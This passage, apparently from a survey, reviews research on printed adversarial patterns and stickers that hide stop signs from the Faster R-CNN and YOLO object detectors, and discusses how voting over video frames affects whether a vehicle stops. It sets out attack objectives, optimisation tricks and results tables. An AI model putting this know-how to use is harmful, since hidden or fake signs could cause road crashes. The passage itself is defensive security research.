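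Larger steps made the search stall. A signed step moves every value by the full amount, however weak its gradient, so a large one easily overshoots. Suppose the score is lowest when a certain pixel is 3 levels brighter. With steps of 10 levels, the program goes to +10, returns to 0 and repeats this indefinitely. With steps of one level, it reaches +3 and stays close to it. A large step may also change which box has the highest score, and the gradient for the old box is a poor guide to the new one. Small steps are slow, though, since changing a pixel by 100 levels takes at least 100 one-level steps.

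Lu, Sibai and Fabry computed the patterns on 60 frames from 12 of the videos, used 5 other videos to decide when to stop, and kept the last 5 for testing. OpenAI's method used thousands of random views, so with only 60 frames it was important to check that the patterns also worked on the test videos.

### A tiny change for one frame, a large one for many

A tiny perturbation was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single frame. The detector found the sign in all 10 of the original frames in this test and in none of the 10 altered ones. But tiny perturbations did not work on other frames, and every pattern that worked across many videos changed the sign's appearance drastically.

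A parallel experiment on faces shows this most clearly. Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed one motionless face in five videos and took 20 frames from each. They computed perturbations of three strengths on three of the videos, and ran a face detector based on Faster R-CNN on all five. The table adds up the frames in which it still found the face:

| Perturbation | Training frames | Validation frames | Test frames |
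|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Medium | 7 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Large | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The small perturbation hid the face in every frame it was made for but in very few others. OpenAI's attack on five fixed scales had similarly failed at the scales in between. The large perturbation hid the face in almost every frame. For stop signs, the large patterns worked equally well on frames they weren't made for. In the test videos, Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 1 of 50 frames altered with the two milder patterns and in none of the 12 altered with the most extreme one.

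### From pasted patterns to printed signs

Lu, Sibai and Fabry then printed the three patterns as signs 30 inches across, each in a darker and a brighter version, and filmed them next to a real stop sign. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found each sign:

| Pattern | Pasted into video | Printed | Real sign beside the print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 (large change) | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
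| Pattern 2 (large change) | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme pattern | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

On these totals, only the extreme pattern clearly worked. Faster R-CNN found it half as often as the real sign beside it. It found Pattern 1 slightly more often than the real sign, and Pattern 2 about equally often. One filming run with Pattern 2 has no count for the real sign. Without that run, the two counts are almost identical, at 76 and 77 of 159 frames.

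The comparison was unfair to the real sign, however, because that sign was only 20 inches across and looked as small as a 30-inch sign one and a half times as far away. Faster R-CNN would probably have detected an unaltered 30-inch sign more often, so Patterns 1 and 2 may have had an effect that doesn't show in these totals. The size difference makes the extreme pattern's result more convincing, because the detector missed that sign more often than the real one even though it was larger.

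A pattern's success in digital tests also predicted its success in print poorly. Pattern 1 worked best of the three when pasted into video but worst when printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar reversal when trying to hide cars from a detector viewing them from above. Strips laid around the car worked best in simulation, but a printed patch on its roof worked best in reality.

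Lu, Sibai and Fabry suspected that the gap came from the camera's sensor, the viewing conditions, printing errors and lighting. The formula they minimized has no term for the colours a printer can produce, whereas RP2's does. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues measured some of these causes, using two standard attacks on five kinds of object. Patches added digitally lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches printed on a professional machine lowered it only to 0.90. Even in a laboratory with constant lighting, 78 percent of pixels changed between photographs taken 30 seconds apart, though that figure includes changes small enough that a robust pattern should easily withstand them.

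*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patches that remained effective after printing and filming, so the gap isn't inevitable. Lu, Sibai and Fabry expected a better model of viewing conditions to narrow the gap in their own method.

### Signs against trees and against the sky

The totals combine two very different settings. In some runs the sign stood in front of trees, and in others against the sky. Separating them changes the picture considerably (the separate counts for Pattern 1 add up to one detection fewer than the paper's total):

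| Pattern | Trees, printed | Trees, real sign | Sky, printed | Sky, real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 58 of 81 (72%) | 80 of 81 (99%) | 62 of 104 (60%) | 29 of 106 (27%) |
| Pattern 2 | 26 of 79 (33%) | 34 of 37 (92%) | 60 of 122 (49%) | 43 of 122 (35%) |
| Extreme pattern | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

In front of trees, Faster R-CNN found the real sign almost every time and all three printed patterns less often. Against the sky, it missed the real sign in more than half of the frames, perhaps because a camera that adjusts to a bright sky leaves the sign dark. Because it missed the real sign so often, the sky runs are a weak test of Patterns 1 and 2. The detector found both more often than the real sign, which was smaller. The extreme pattern is the only one it found less often than the real sign in both settings.

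The brighter print of the extreme pattern gave the best single result, in front of trees. Across all distances, Faster R-CNN detected it in 1 of 35 frames and the real sign in 29 of 35. A majority vote over three or more of those frames would always have missed the printed sign. Lu and colleagues had relied on such a vote in July to protect the car, and three of them helped make the sign that would defeat it, at least at this location.

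Chen and colleagues objected that the perturbation was very large and that the poor contrast with the background made the sign "hard to see even by human". Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves suggested that poor contrast with a tree might explain one of their successes. The counts partly support the objection. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN detected the same bright print in 22 of 65 frames, about as often as the real sign (20 of 61). The darker print kept some of its effect there. Faster R-CNN detected it in 43 of 67 frames, compared with 60 of 67 for the real sign, so poor contrast with leaves cannot explain the whole effect.

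If the pattern worked mostly by blending into the trees, an attacker could have painted the sign green instead of computing a pattern. Lu, Sibai and Fabry could have tested this by printing a random pattern with the same colours and contrast, but they report no such control. Xie and colleagues had run a digital version of that test. When they shuffled their perturbations at random, Faster R-CNN's score was almost unchanged at 71.97.

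Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in their own attack by altering only the red part of the sign and leaving the white lettering intact. In one of their drive-by tests, Faster R-CNN recognized the altered sign in 1 of 405 frames and an ordinary sign beside it in all of them. People would notice the alteration but could still read the word "STOP", so an attack could fool Faster R-CNN without hiding the sign from people.

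### Weak up close

The printed signs worked best from far away. Adding up all three patterns gives these detection rates for Faster R-CNN:

| Distance | Trees, printed | Trees, real sign | Sky, printed | Sky, real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 17% | 88% | 14% | 15% |
| Medium | 63% | 100% | 50% | 22% |
| Near | 55% | 100% | 95% | 83% |

The far row for trees is the most informative because the detector usually found the real sign there but usually missed the printed ones. Against the sky at that distance, it missed both, so the low rate for printed signs is not evidence of an attack. Up close, it found printed signs in more than half of the frames in front of trees and in nearly all of them against the sky. Lu, Sibai and Fabry concluded that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign.

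This is the opposite of what the July argument depended on, that the first frames of an approach would be the reliable ones. One likely reason is that a detector is already less sure of a small sign, so the pattern doesn't have to lower the score as much. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes another test, in which a vehicle drove from 50 m away toward a stop sign printed using Chen and colleagues' method. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 m and 20 m.

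Other patterns weaken with distance. When *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested printed patches, the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to 9 m. A patch's fine detail is lost at that range, but large shapes that cover a whole sign remain visible.

### Partial transfer to YOLO

Lu, Sibai and Fabry also ran YOLO on the signs they had designed to fool Faster R-CNN. YOLO easily found signs with tiny perturbations made for a single frame. They estimated that the large patterns, pasted into video, fooled it about half the time. Their counts support this estimate only when the sign was against trees, where YOLO found it in 47 of 104 frames. Against the sky, YOLO found it in 138 of 156.

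With printed signs, YOLO found Pattern 1 in 83 percent of frames, Pattern 2 in 64 percent and the extreme pattern in 50 percent, more often than Faster R-CNN in each case. There are no YOLO counts for the real sign, so YOLO might have missed some of these signs even without the patterns. But it missed the bright extreme print in front of trees in 31 of 35 frames, including 6 of the 7 taken from nearby, where an ordinary sign should be easy to find. When Lu, Sibai and Fabry fitted a statistical model to predict which attacks would succeed, the choice of detector mattered most, followed by whether the sign was printed, and then distance.

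### Stickers and smoothing

Covering a whole sign is conspicuous, so Lu, Sibai and Fabry also tried to confine the pattern to a small region that a sticker could cover. This failed even with a very large number of steps and extreme changes. Patches pasted in by computer sometimes hid a distant stop sign, but never one at medium or close range, and never a face.

This failure may have come from the search rather than from a limit on what stickers can do. The rival group reported working stickers later the same month. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018) also minimized the highest stop-sign score, but they did so over simulated changes of perspective, size and position.

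The large patterns did resist simple defences. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) had proposed cleaning an image before a classifier sees it. One of its methods, total variation minimization, replaces the image with a similar one that has less fine-scale variation. Lu, Sibai and Fabry tried this kind of smoothing, and also halved each frame's resolution and enlarged it again. They left out a third method, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean ones, because they assumed that a detector must keep up with a video camera. These are the frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign, with the three patterns added together:

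| Attack | No defence | Resolution halved | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one frame | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Made for many frames, pasted in | 12 of 260 (5%) | 27 of 260 (10%) | 19 of 260 (7%) |
| Made for many frames, printed | 285 of 595 (48%) | 274 of 595 (46%) | 289 of 595 (49%) |

Halving the resolution averages neighbouring pixels, as doubling the distance to the sign does. This averaging erased every perturbation in the first row, which confirms the July argument about scale for the kind of perturbation it addressed. The other two rows show that a pattern built for many views is almost unaffected. Lu, Sibai and Fabry suggested that a tiny perturbation adds up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance can upset, while a large one presents the network with shapes that it recognizes as something else.

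*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also overcame total variation minimization and rebuilding images from patches, but it used attacks on classifiers that were tailored to those defences. The December signs still fooled the detector after smoothing, although they had not been designed to withstand it.

Defences built against patches have done better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, two of them removed the effect of a printed patch. But these defences find a suspicious region and suppress it, which suits a small patch on a large object. When the pattern covers the entire sign, suppressing it could remove the sign too.

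### Whether box prediction protects a detector

Lu, Sibai and Fabry needed large perturbations for every pattern that worked across views, which they took as a sign that the box prediction step acts as "a form of natural defense". This continues the October argument that a detector's shifting boxes should disrupt a pattern.

The Illinois group's own results with single frames count against the idea that predicting boxes makes a detector harder to fool. Faster R-CNN predicted boxes in those frames too, and a tiny perturbation still hid the sign every time. The perturbation had to be larger to work in many frames, but the same is true for classifiers, which don't predict boxes. Athalye's cat needed a larger perturbation to survive rotation, and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers for classifiers were solid black and white. Isolating the effect of box prediction would require attacking a classifier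 on the same frames, cropped to the sign, and comparing how large the perturbations had to be, which the December paper does not do.

Xie and colleagues had found that box prediction makes a detector harder to attack. When they attacked only the 300 or so regions that Faster R-CNN normally proposes, it could propose new regions in the altered image and label those correctly. They solved this by attacking about 3,000 overlapping regions at once, so that any new region would lie within a few pixels of one they had already covered. This took more work, but the perturbation remained invisible.

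Later work points to a different part of the detector, the backbone, which is the network that extracts features from the image. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, reduced an ordinary Faster R-CNN's average precision from 80.4 to almost zero by changing colour values by at most 8 levels. They then trained three detectors to resist attacks, all with the same backbone but with very different methods of finding boxes. Under attack, the three scored 25.5, 25.2 and 27.7. Giving them all a better backbone raised the scores to 32.4, 31.7 and 32.0, so the backbone mattered more than the method of finding boxes.

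Li and colleagues attacked one digital image at a time, so shifting boxes could still add some protection when a camera moves. But in at least some of the successful December attacks, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, Faster R-CNN still drew a box in the right place around the altered sign and gave it the wrong label, such as "vase".

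## December 2017 to 2018: stickers and posters that hide stop signs from YOLO and Faster R-CNN

Lu, Sibai and Fabry had tried and failed to hide a stop sign from a detector with a pattern small enough for a sticker. On 21 December 2017, the team behind RP2 released a short note reporting success with stickers on a real sign. They filmed the sign with an approaching camera, and YOLO missed it in almost every frame. In a blog post that month, Evtimov and colleagues wrote that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the sign only when the camera was about 3 to 4 feet away, which is far too late for a car to stop.

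The note gave no detection rates and did not fully describe the algorithm. In April 2018, Chen and colleagues complained that the algorithm was missing and that the video showed only a short-range indoor test. They had meanwhile built their own attack on Faster R-CNN, ShapeShifter, and tested it from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues presented the RP2 team's algorithm and detection rates at a USENIX security workshop in August.

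### Pushing down 1,805 scores

The version of YOLO that the RP2 team attacked lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and predicts five boxes for each cell. To hide a sign, the attacker has to keep the stop-sign score below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes. RP2's original loss does not fit this task, because it expects a single list of label probabilities for the whole image. Eykholt and colleagues replaced it with the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the output:

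$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\, b} \; P(s, b, y, f_\theta(x))$$

Here *x* is the scene with the altered sign, *s* indexes the grid cells, *b* indexes the boxes in each cell, and *y* is the label "stop sign". Lu, Sibai and Fabry had minimized the same kind of maximum for Faster R-CNN.

The average score over the boxes would be a worse guide than the maximum. Suppose three boxes cover the sign, with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the threshold is YOLO's default of 0.25. One pattern lowers the scores to 0.6, 0 and 0, and another lowers all three to 0.24. The first pattern gives the lower average (0.20 against 0.24), but YOLO still reports the sign because one box scores above the threshold. The second pattern gives the lower maximum and hides the sign.

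The team's first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, where other cells must detect it against different surroundings. So in each round of the search, the program placed the sign at a new random position and rotation. The team had relied on photographs for the classifiers, but it simulated these changes because fitting a pattern to photographs of a sign that can appear anywhere in a scene was too complicated.

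They also replaced the term that penalized the size of the perturbation. It had produced pixelated patterns, which worked less well as the camera moved away. The new term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\delta_{i+1,j} - \delta_{i,j}| + |\delta_{i,j+1} - \delta_{i,j}|$$

The two small grids used earlier to explain the July argument about scale illustrate the effect. All 16 pixels differ from the original by 8 levels in both the chessboard and the pattern of two-pixel blocks, so a penalty on size is the same for both. But all 24 pairs of neighbours in the chessboard differ by 16 levels, for a total variation of 384, while only 8 pairs do in the block pattern, for a total of 128. The program therefore favours the blocks, which a camera can still resolve from twice the distance. Eykholt and colleagues report that smoother patterns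 increased the attack's range, which supports the Illinois group's argument about scale and shows how an attacker can use it.

### Filming from 30 feet

The team altered stop signs in two ways, either laying a full-size poster over a real sign or placing one rectangular sticker near the top and another near the bottom. They filmed each sign indoors and outdoors, starting 30 feet away and continuing until it was completely out of view. They had computed both patterns to fool YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attacks transfer to a different detector.

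| Altered sign | Frames YOLO missed | Frames Faster R-CNN missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

(The team ran both detectors on the same videos, and the paper does not explain why the frame totals differ.)

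The indoor results for YOLO agree with the blog post. YOLO found the sign in 14 to 15 percent of the frames, and the last 4 of the 30 feet would account for about 13 percent if the camera moved at a steady speed. Outdoors, YOLO found the sign about twice as often. The paper does not give the distances of the extra detections. Any in the last few feet would come too late to stop the car, but a cluster at 25 feet might give a slow car time to stop.

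Thirty feet is also a short range, because a car at 50 km/h would have to start braking farther away to stop at the sign. The camera that recorded these frames moved more slowly than a car normally does. If it recorded 30 frames a second, it covered the 30 feet in about 8 seconds, which is walking pace. Eykholt and colleagues list moving vehicles among the settings they had yet to test.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers report no rates for an unaltered sign. For YOLO indoors, this probably makes little difference. With the camera assumed in the earlier table of distances, a 30-inch sign at 30 feet is about 40 pixels wide in this version of YOLO's input, and it gets bigger as the camera approaches. The researchers had also lowered the threshold to 10 percent, so YOLO would report a sign even at low confidence. It would be very unlikely to miss 85 percent of unaltered signs under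 those conditions.

The outdoor transfer results are much less certain. Faster R-CNN can also miss real signs outdoors, as it did in the Illinois group's runs with the sky behind the sign. Without a clean sign filmed in the same place, nobody can tell whether the stickers contributed to the 18.9 percent miss rate. The team's Faster R-CNN program also had a high default confidence threshold of 80 percent, which makes misses more likely. The poster therefore may not have been equally strong against both detectors, even though its indoor rates were nearly identical (85.6 and 85.9 percent).

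With the stickers, YOLO began to detect the sign again very often as the camera came close and part of the sign left the frame. The poster kept working, and the team thought this was because some of its pattern was always in view, whereas a sticker can leave the frame while the rest of the sign stays visible.

The paper also describes the opposite attack, in which stickers make YOLO report stop signs that do not exist. The program first raises YOLO's confidence score for a box containing any object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign. With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames filmed from within 10 feet, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary. Such stickers could make a car brake for no reason, without the attacker having to touch a road sign.

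### ShapeShifter and the proposed regions

Chen and colleagues attacked the second stage of Faster R-CNN, where they had to change the label in every proposed region that covers the sign. ShapeShifter therefore averages the loss over the regions, and uses EOT to average again over random views:

$$\min_{x'} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\left(M_t(x, \tanh(x')),\, y'\right)\right] + c \cdot \lVert \tanh(x') - x_o \rVert_2^2$$

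The operation *M_t* shifts, rotates and rescales the altered sign, then pastes it into a background photograph *x*. *L_i* is the loss for the target label *y'* in region *i*, and *m* is the number of regions. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the range of valid colour values, so the program can try any number without producing an invalid colour. The last term measures how much the altered sign differs from the ordinary sign *x_o*, and *c* sets the weight of that term. A small *c* gives a more conspicuous sign that withstands more physical distortion.

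Faster R-CNN discards near-duplicate regions between its two stages, and the attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through this choice to keep or discard. At each step, ShapeShifter therefore runs the first stage on the current image and holds the surviving regions fixed while it computes the gradient for the second stage. It then changes the sign slightly and runs the first stage again, because the regions move as the sign changes. Xie and colleagues had also had to deal with moving regions.

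Chen and colleagues designed signs with three aims: to make the detector see a person, to make it see a sports ball, and to make it see anything except a stop sign. They made a strong and a weak version of each. They then photographed the six prints indoors from the same 15 positions that the RP2 team had used for its classifiers, always pointing the camera at the sign. The table counts the photographs in which Faster R-CNN did not give "stop sign" as its most confident answer:

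| Distance | Photographs | Person, strong | Sports ball, strong | Any wrong label, strong | Person, weak | Sports ball, weak | Any wrong label, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 ft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 ft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 ft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25–40 ft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

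The strong "person" sign produced its target label in 13 photographs. The strong "sports ball" sign did so in only 6, mostly taken from 20 feet or farther. At closer range, Faster R-CNN usually labeled it a cake.

The indoor test did not include a clean sign, but the six prints partly serve as controls for one another. In 14 of the 15 positions, Faster R-CNN recognized at least one print as a stop sign, so those positions were not too difficult for it. At 40 feet, it recognized the weak "person" sign with 95 percent confidence.

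The weak "sports ball" sign is a useful case for the argument about successive frames. It fooled the detector in all five photographs from 20 to 40 feet, none of the five from 10 and 15 feet, and three of the five from 5 feet. A car traveling at 20 mph would start to recognize this sign at about the point where it could no longer stop in time.

### Three drives with a real sign alongside

For the drive-by tests, Chen and colleagues put a real stop sign next to each strong print in a parking lot. They drove toward the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph, filming with a phone on the windshield at 24 frames a second. They ran Faster R-CNN on every frame and counted any detection with a score of at least 30 percent, which is a stricter test of the attack than the default threshold of 50 percent.

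| Altered sign | Frames | Real sign detected | Altered sign detected as a stop sign | Altered sign given another label | Nothing detected at the altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is the strongest result from either team. The detector found the real sign in all 1,217 frames and recognized an altered one in only one frame. Both signs stood in the same light and at nearly the same distance, so ordinary misses cannot explain the difference. At 24 frames a second, 405 frames last about 17 seconds, long enough for a car to travel 200 feet at 8 mph, so the count seems to include the whole approach. A majority vote over any three or more successive frames would have missed the altered sign.

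The control was imperfect because the researchers compared a print with a manufactured sign. Some of the misses at long range might be due to the printing, since even clean prints were harder to detect than a real sign in the July drive. But poor printing would not hide a full-size stop sign from a nearby camera, and Faster R-CNN easily detected several of the weak prints indoors.

In most frames, the detector found nothing where the altered sign stood. The attack computed for a specific label mostly worked by making the sign disappear, and the "person" label appeared in just under half of the frames of its drive. The most surprising result came from the sign with no target label. Faster R-CNN had recognized it as a stop sign indoors from 25 and 40 feet but never did in 367 frames outdoors, so one photograph per position is evidently a rough guide to what happens in a video.

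### Scale, angle, box position and surroundings

The two new attacks give a different answer to each of the objections that Lu and colleagues had raised in October.

The drive-by tests are convincing evidence that the attacks survive changes in scale. The image of a sign grows tenfold between 200 and 20 feet, and this time nobody cropped it and resized it to a standard size before passing it to the network. Unlike the printed Illinois signs, ShapeShifter's signs kept fooling the detector when the camera came close. Eykholt and colleagues, whose own tests stopped at 30 feet, still expected their patterns to fail at longer distances. In poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, the camera could capture only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the perturbation failed. They suggested that an attacker might then have to change the sign's outline, for example by attaching things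 to its edges.

The Illinois group was more nearly right about viewing angle. Faster R-CNN recognized all six of Chen and colleagues' signs, strong and weak, at 60 degrees, and four of them at 45 degrees. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion of a slanted view when they computed the patterns. This hinders the attacker little on a straight road, where a sign that faces the traffic does not look slanted, but more on a bend.

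Later work suggests that the limit came from the method. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) put ShapeShifter's range at no more than 12 m and 15 degrees. This slightly understates it, since ShapeShifter's strong signs also worked at 30 degrees from 5 and 10 feet. Their own signs worked from 1 to 25 m away and up to 60 degrees to either side, with success rates of up to 92.4 percent. Besides lowering the detector's final score, the researchers pushed the features in its inner layers away from those of an ordinary stop sign, and they reported that this extended the distance and angle by 7 percent. In different outdoor settings, the success rates were over 60 percent against YOLOv3 and 78 percent against Faster R-CNN.

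The objection about shifting boxes described a real difficulty, as the RP2 team's fragile first patterns had shown. But when the team moved the sign at random during the search, the resulting pattern made YOLO miss the sign in most frames. ShapeShifter handled the difficulty in Faster R-CNN by recomputing the regions at every step. Both attacks averaged over the position of the box along with other varying conditions.

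Chen and colleagues left the scene around the altered sign unchanged, and the detector still missed the sign. The real sign beside it had almost exactly the same background, so the background did not help the detector enough to find the altered one. But they tested in a parking lot, which lacks the kerbs, crossings and junctions that might lead a detector to expect a stop sign, and neither team tested an altered sign at an actual intersection. To account for this kind of context, Zhao and colleagues computed their patterns against backgrounds where stop signs usually appear, which they collected from the internet.

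The remaining point from October, that 32-by-32-pixel images are unusually easy to attack, no longer mattered much, because both teams had now fooled detectors that received the whole scene at normal resolution.

### Conspicuous signs and unfamiliar detectors

Both attacks were easy to notice. Chen and colleagues left the white lettering alone because people notice colour changes more on light surfaces, but they changed the red areas heavily. They admit that the strong "sports ball" sign looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in one corner, and that this "might seem unfair".

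The less conspicuous signs were much less effective. Across the three aims, the strong signs succeeded in 39 of 45 indoor photographs and the weak ones in 18. Different printers may explain some of that gap, because the researchers printed the strong signs on a photo printer and the weak ones on another machine.

The changes to the signs are conspicuous, so perhaps any large alteration would have fooled the detectors. Chen and colleagues show four photographs of unusual stop signs, including some with graffiti, stickers or text in a foreign language. Their detector recognized all four, three of them with 99 percent confidence, which suggests that ordinary damage is not enough. But the photographs come from COCO, the dataset used to train the detector, so those signs may have been in its training data. A better test would have been to print a random pattern with the same colours and coverage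 as the calculated one, but neither team did this.

Both were also white-box attacks. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues gave the indoor photographs of their strong signs to seven other detectors, also trained on COCO. SSD, like YOLO, predicts boxes and labels in one pass, while R-FCN works in two stages. The table shows in how many of the 15 photographs each detector still reported a stop sign:

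| Detector | Backbone | Person | Sports ball | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the one attacked) | Inception-v2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN | ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD | MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
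| SSD | Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

The first row is slightly worse for the attacker than the earlier indoor results because it includes every stop-sign box, even when the detector was more confident in another label. This is arguably fairer, since a car might stop for any such box.

The seven other detectors found the sign with no target label in 102 of 105 photographs, the "sports ball" sign in 75 and the "person" sign in 60. Fooling one detector was therefore a poor predictor of fooling another, and the exceptions follow no obvious rule. The "person" sign fooled R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone in most photographs, but never fooled Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone. Chen and colleagues attribute the signs' poor results on other detectors to their method, since patterns refined over many steps against one model often fail on others.

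The RP2 team's poster can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' result because the two teams used different detection thresholds, although it seems to transfer much better, at 85.9 percent indoors. If Faster R-CNN gives an altered sign a score of 60 percent, Eykholt and colleagues count a miss, while Chen and colleagues count a detection.

A later attack transferred better between models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average transfer success of 90 percent for altered stop signs, and 95 percent against two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. A different type of model can still be hard to fool with the same sign. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a test drive toward a ShapeShifter sign in which the vehicle ran both a detector and a segmentation model,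 which marks the pixels belonging to each object. The segmentation model still found the sign at the distances where the detector failed.

In 2018 neither team had tested its signs on a real driving system. Chen and colleagues doubted that such a system would use an off-the-shelf detector, since these detectors recognize objects that a car has little reason to recognize, such as sports balls. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to act on a majority of predictions, and noted that YOLO had missed their signs in most frames. They left open whether that would mislead the rest of the car's control system.

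## 2019 to 2026: from missed frames to what the vehicle does

By the end of 2018, printed signs had made detectors miss a stop sign in frame after frame, but nobody had tested such a sign on a vehicle that had to decide whether to brake. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues had expected a majority vote over frames to protect the car. Whether a vehicle obeys the sign depends on how it combines its frames and where along the approach the detector misses the sign. Later researchers measured both factors in simulated vehicles and production cars.

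### Nine frames and two rules

Suppose a vehicle decides from nine frames, and its detector misses the sign in each frame with probability *p*. Under a majority vote, the vehicle misses the sign if the detector misses it in at least five frames. Under a memory rule, the vehicle stores the sign as soon as the detector finds it once, so only nine misses out of nine will hide it. If the misses are independent of one another, the chances of missing the sign are

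$$P_{\text{vote}} = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{memory}} = p^9$$

| Chance of a miss in one frame | Majority vote misses the sign | Memory rule misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 72.5% | 93% | 6% |

The last row uses the rate at which YOLO missed the RP2 team's poster outdoors. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. It nearly eliminates errors that occur in a fifth of frames, but when the detector misses the sign in most frames, the vehicle nearly always misses it. With the memory rule, the vehicle still finds the sign 94 percent of the time.

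A vehicle's memory can also retain false detections. If a detector reports a nonexistent stop sign in 1 percent of frames, a vehicle that stores a sign after one detection will store a false one in about 9 percent of nine-frame windows, while a majority vote will almost never do so. A designer may therefore require two or three detections before the vehicle reacts, which gives up some of the protection against hidden signs.

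### Misses that come in blocks

Real misses are correlated, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same image. Suppose the nine frames come from 45 m, 40 m and so on down to 5 m, and the detector finds the sign in only two of them. If those are the frames at 45 m and 40 m, a vehicle with memory has plenty of time to stop. If they are the frames at 10 m and 5 m, the vehicle still stores the sign, but too late, because it needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h. The two cases have the same miss rate and differ only in the order of hits and misses.

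Zhao and colleagues supply direct evidence of such blocks. They put stickers over 20 to 25 percent of a real stop sign on a pole and filmed it from 25 m down to about 1 m. Outdoors, one design hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 53 percent of 963 frames, but in at least 93 percent of its best run of 100 successive frames beyond 10 m. If each frame independently had a 53 percent chance of a miss, the rate over 100 frames would typically vary by only about 5 points either way, so chance cannot explain that result.

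They chose 100 frames because that is 3.3 seconds of video, which they considered long enough to mislead a vehicle's decision. But the camera was moving slowly. If its speed was steady, it covered only about 2.5 m of the approach in 100 frames, and a car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. Distance is therefore a better measure than the number of consecutive frames for comparing tests at different speeds.

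The stickers worked best from far away. Averaged over angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, they hid the sign in 89 percent of frames at 20 to 25 m and in 70 percent at 10 to 15 m. Zhao and colleagues explain that the detector becomes more capable as the sign appears bigger. More surprisingly, the stickers also worked better from the side than head-on. Over the whole range from 5 to 25 m, they hid the sign in 83 percent of frames at 60 degrees but only 60 percent head-on. YOLOv3 found the clean sign about as well from the side as from the front, so ordinary misses do not explain the difference. ShapeShifter had failed at 60 degrees.

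Zhao and colleagues then filmed from a car that started 25 m away, with the sign at the right of a straight road or on the corner of a crossroad where the car turned left. YOLOv3 missed the sign in 75 percent of frames on the straight road at 6 km/h and in 72 percent at 30 km/h. On the turn, the rates were 64 and 60 percent. Speed had little effect on how often the detector missed the sign, but it affects whether a car can stop in time. If the detector finds the sign only within the last 10 m, a car at 30 km/h can still stop, because it needs 5 m at the braking rate assumed earlier. A car at 60 km/h needs 20 m and cannot. Zhao and colleagues did not connect the detector to a vehicle's controls, so their test does not show how a car would respond to the missed frames.

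### A simulated car at the stop line

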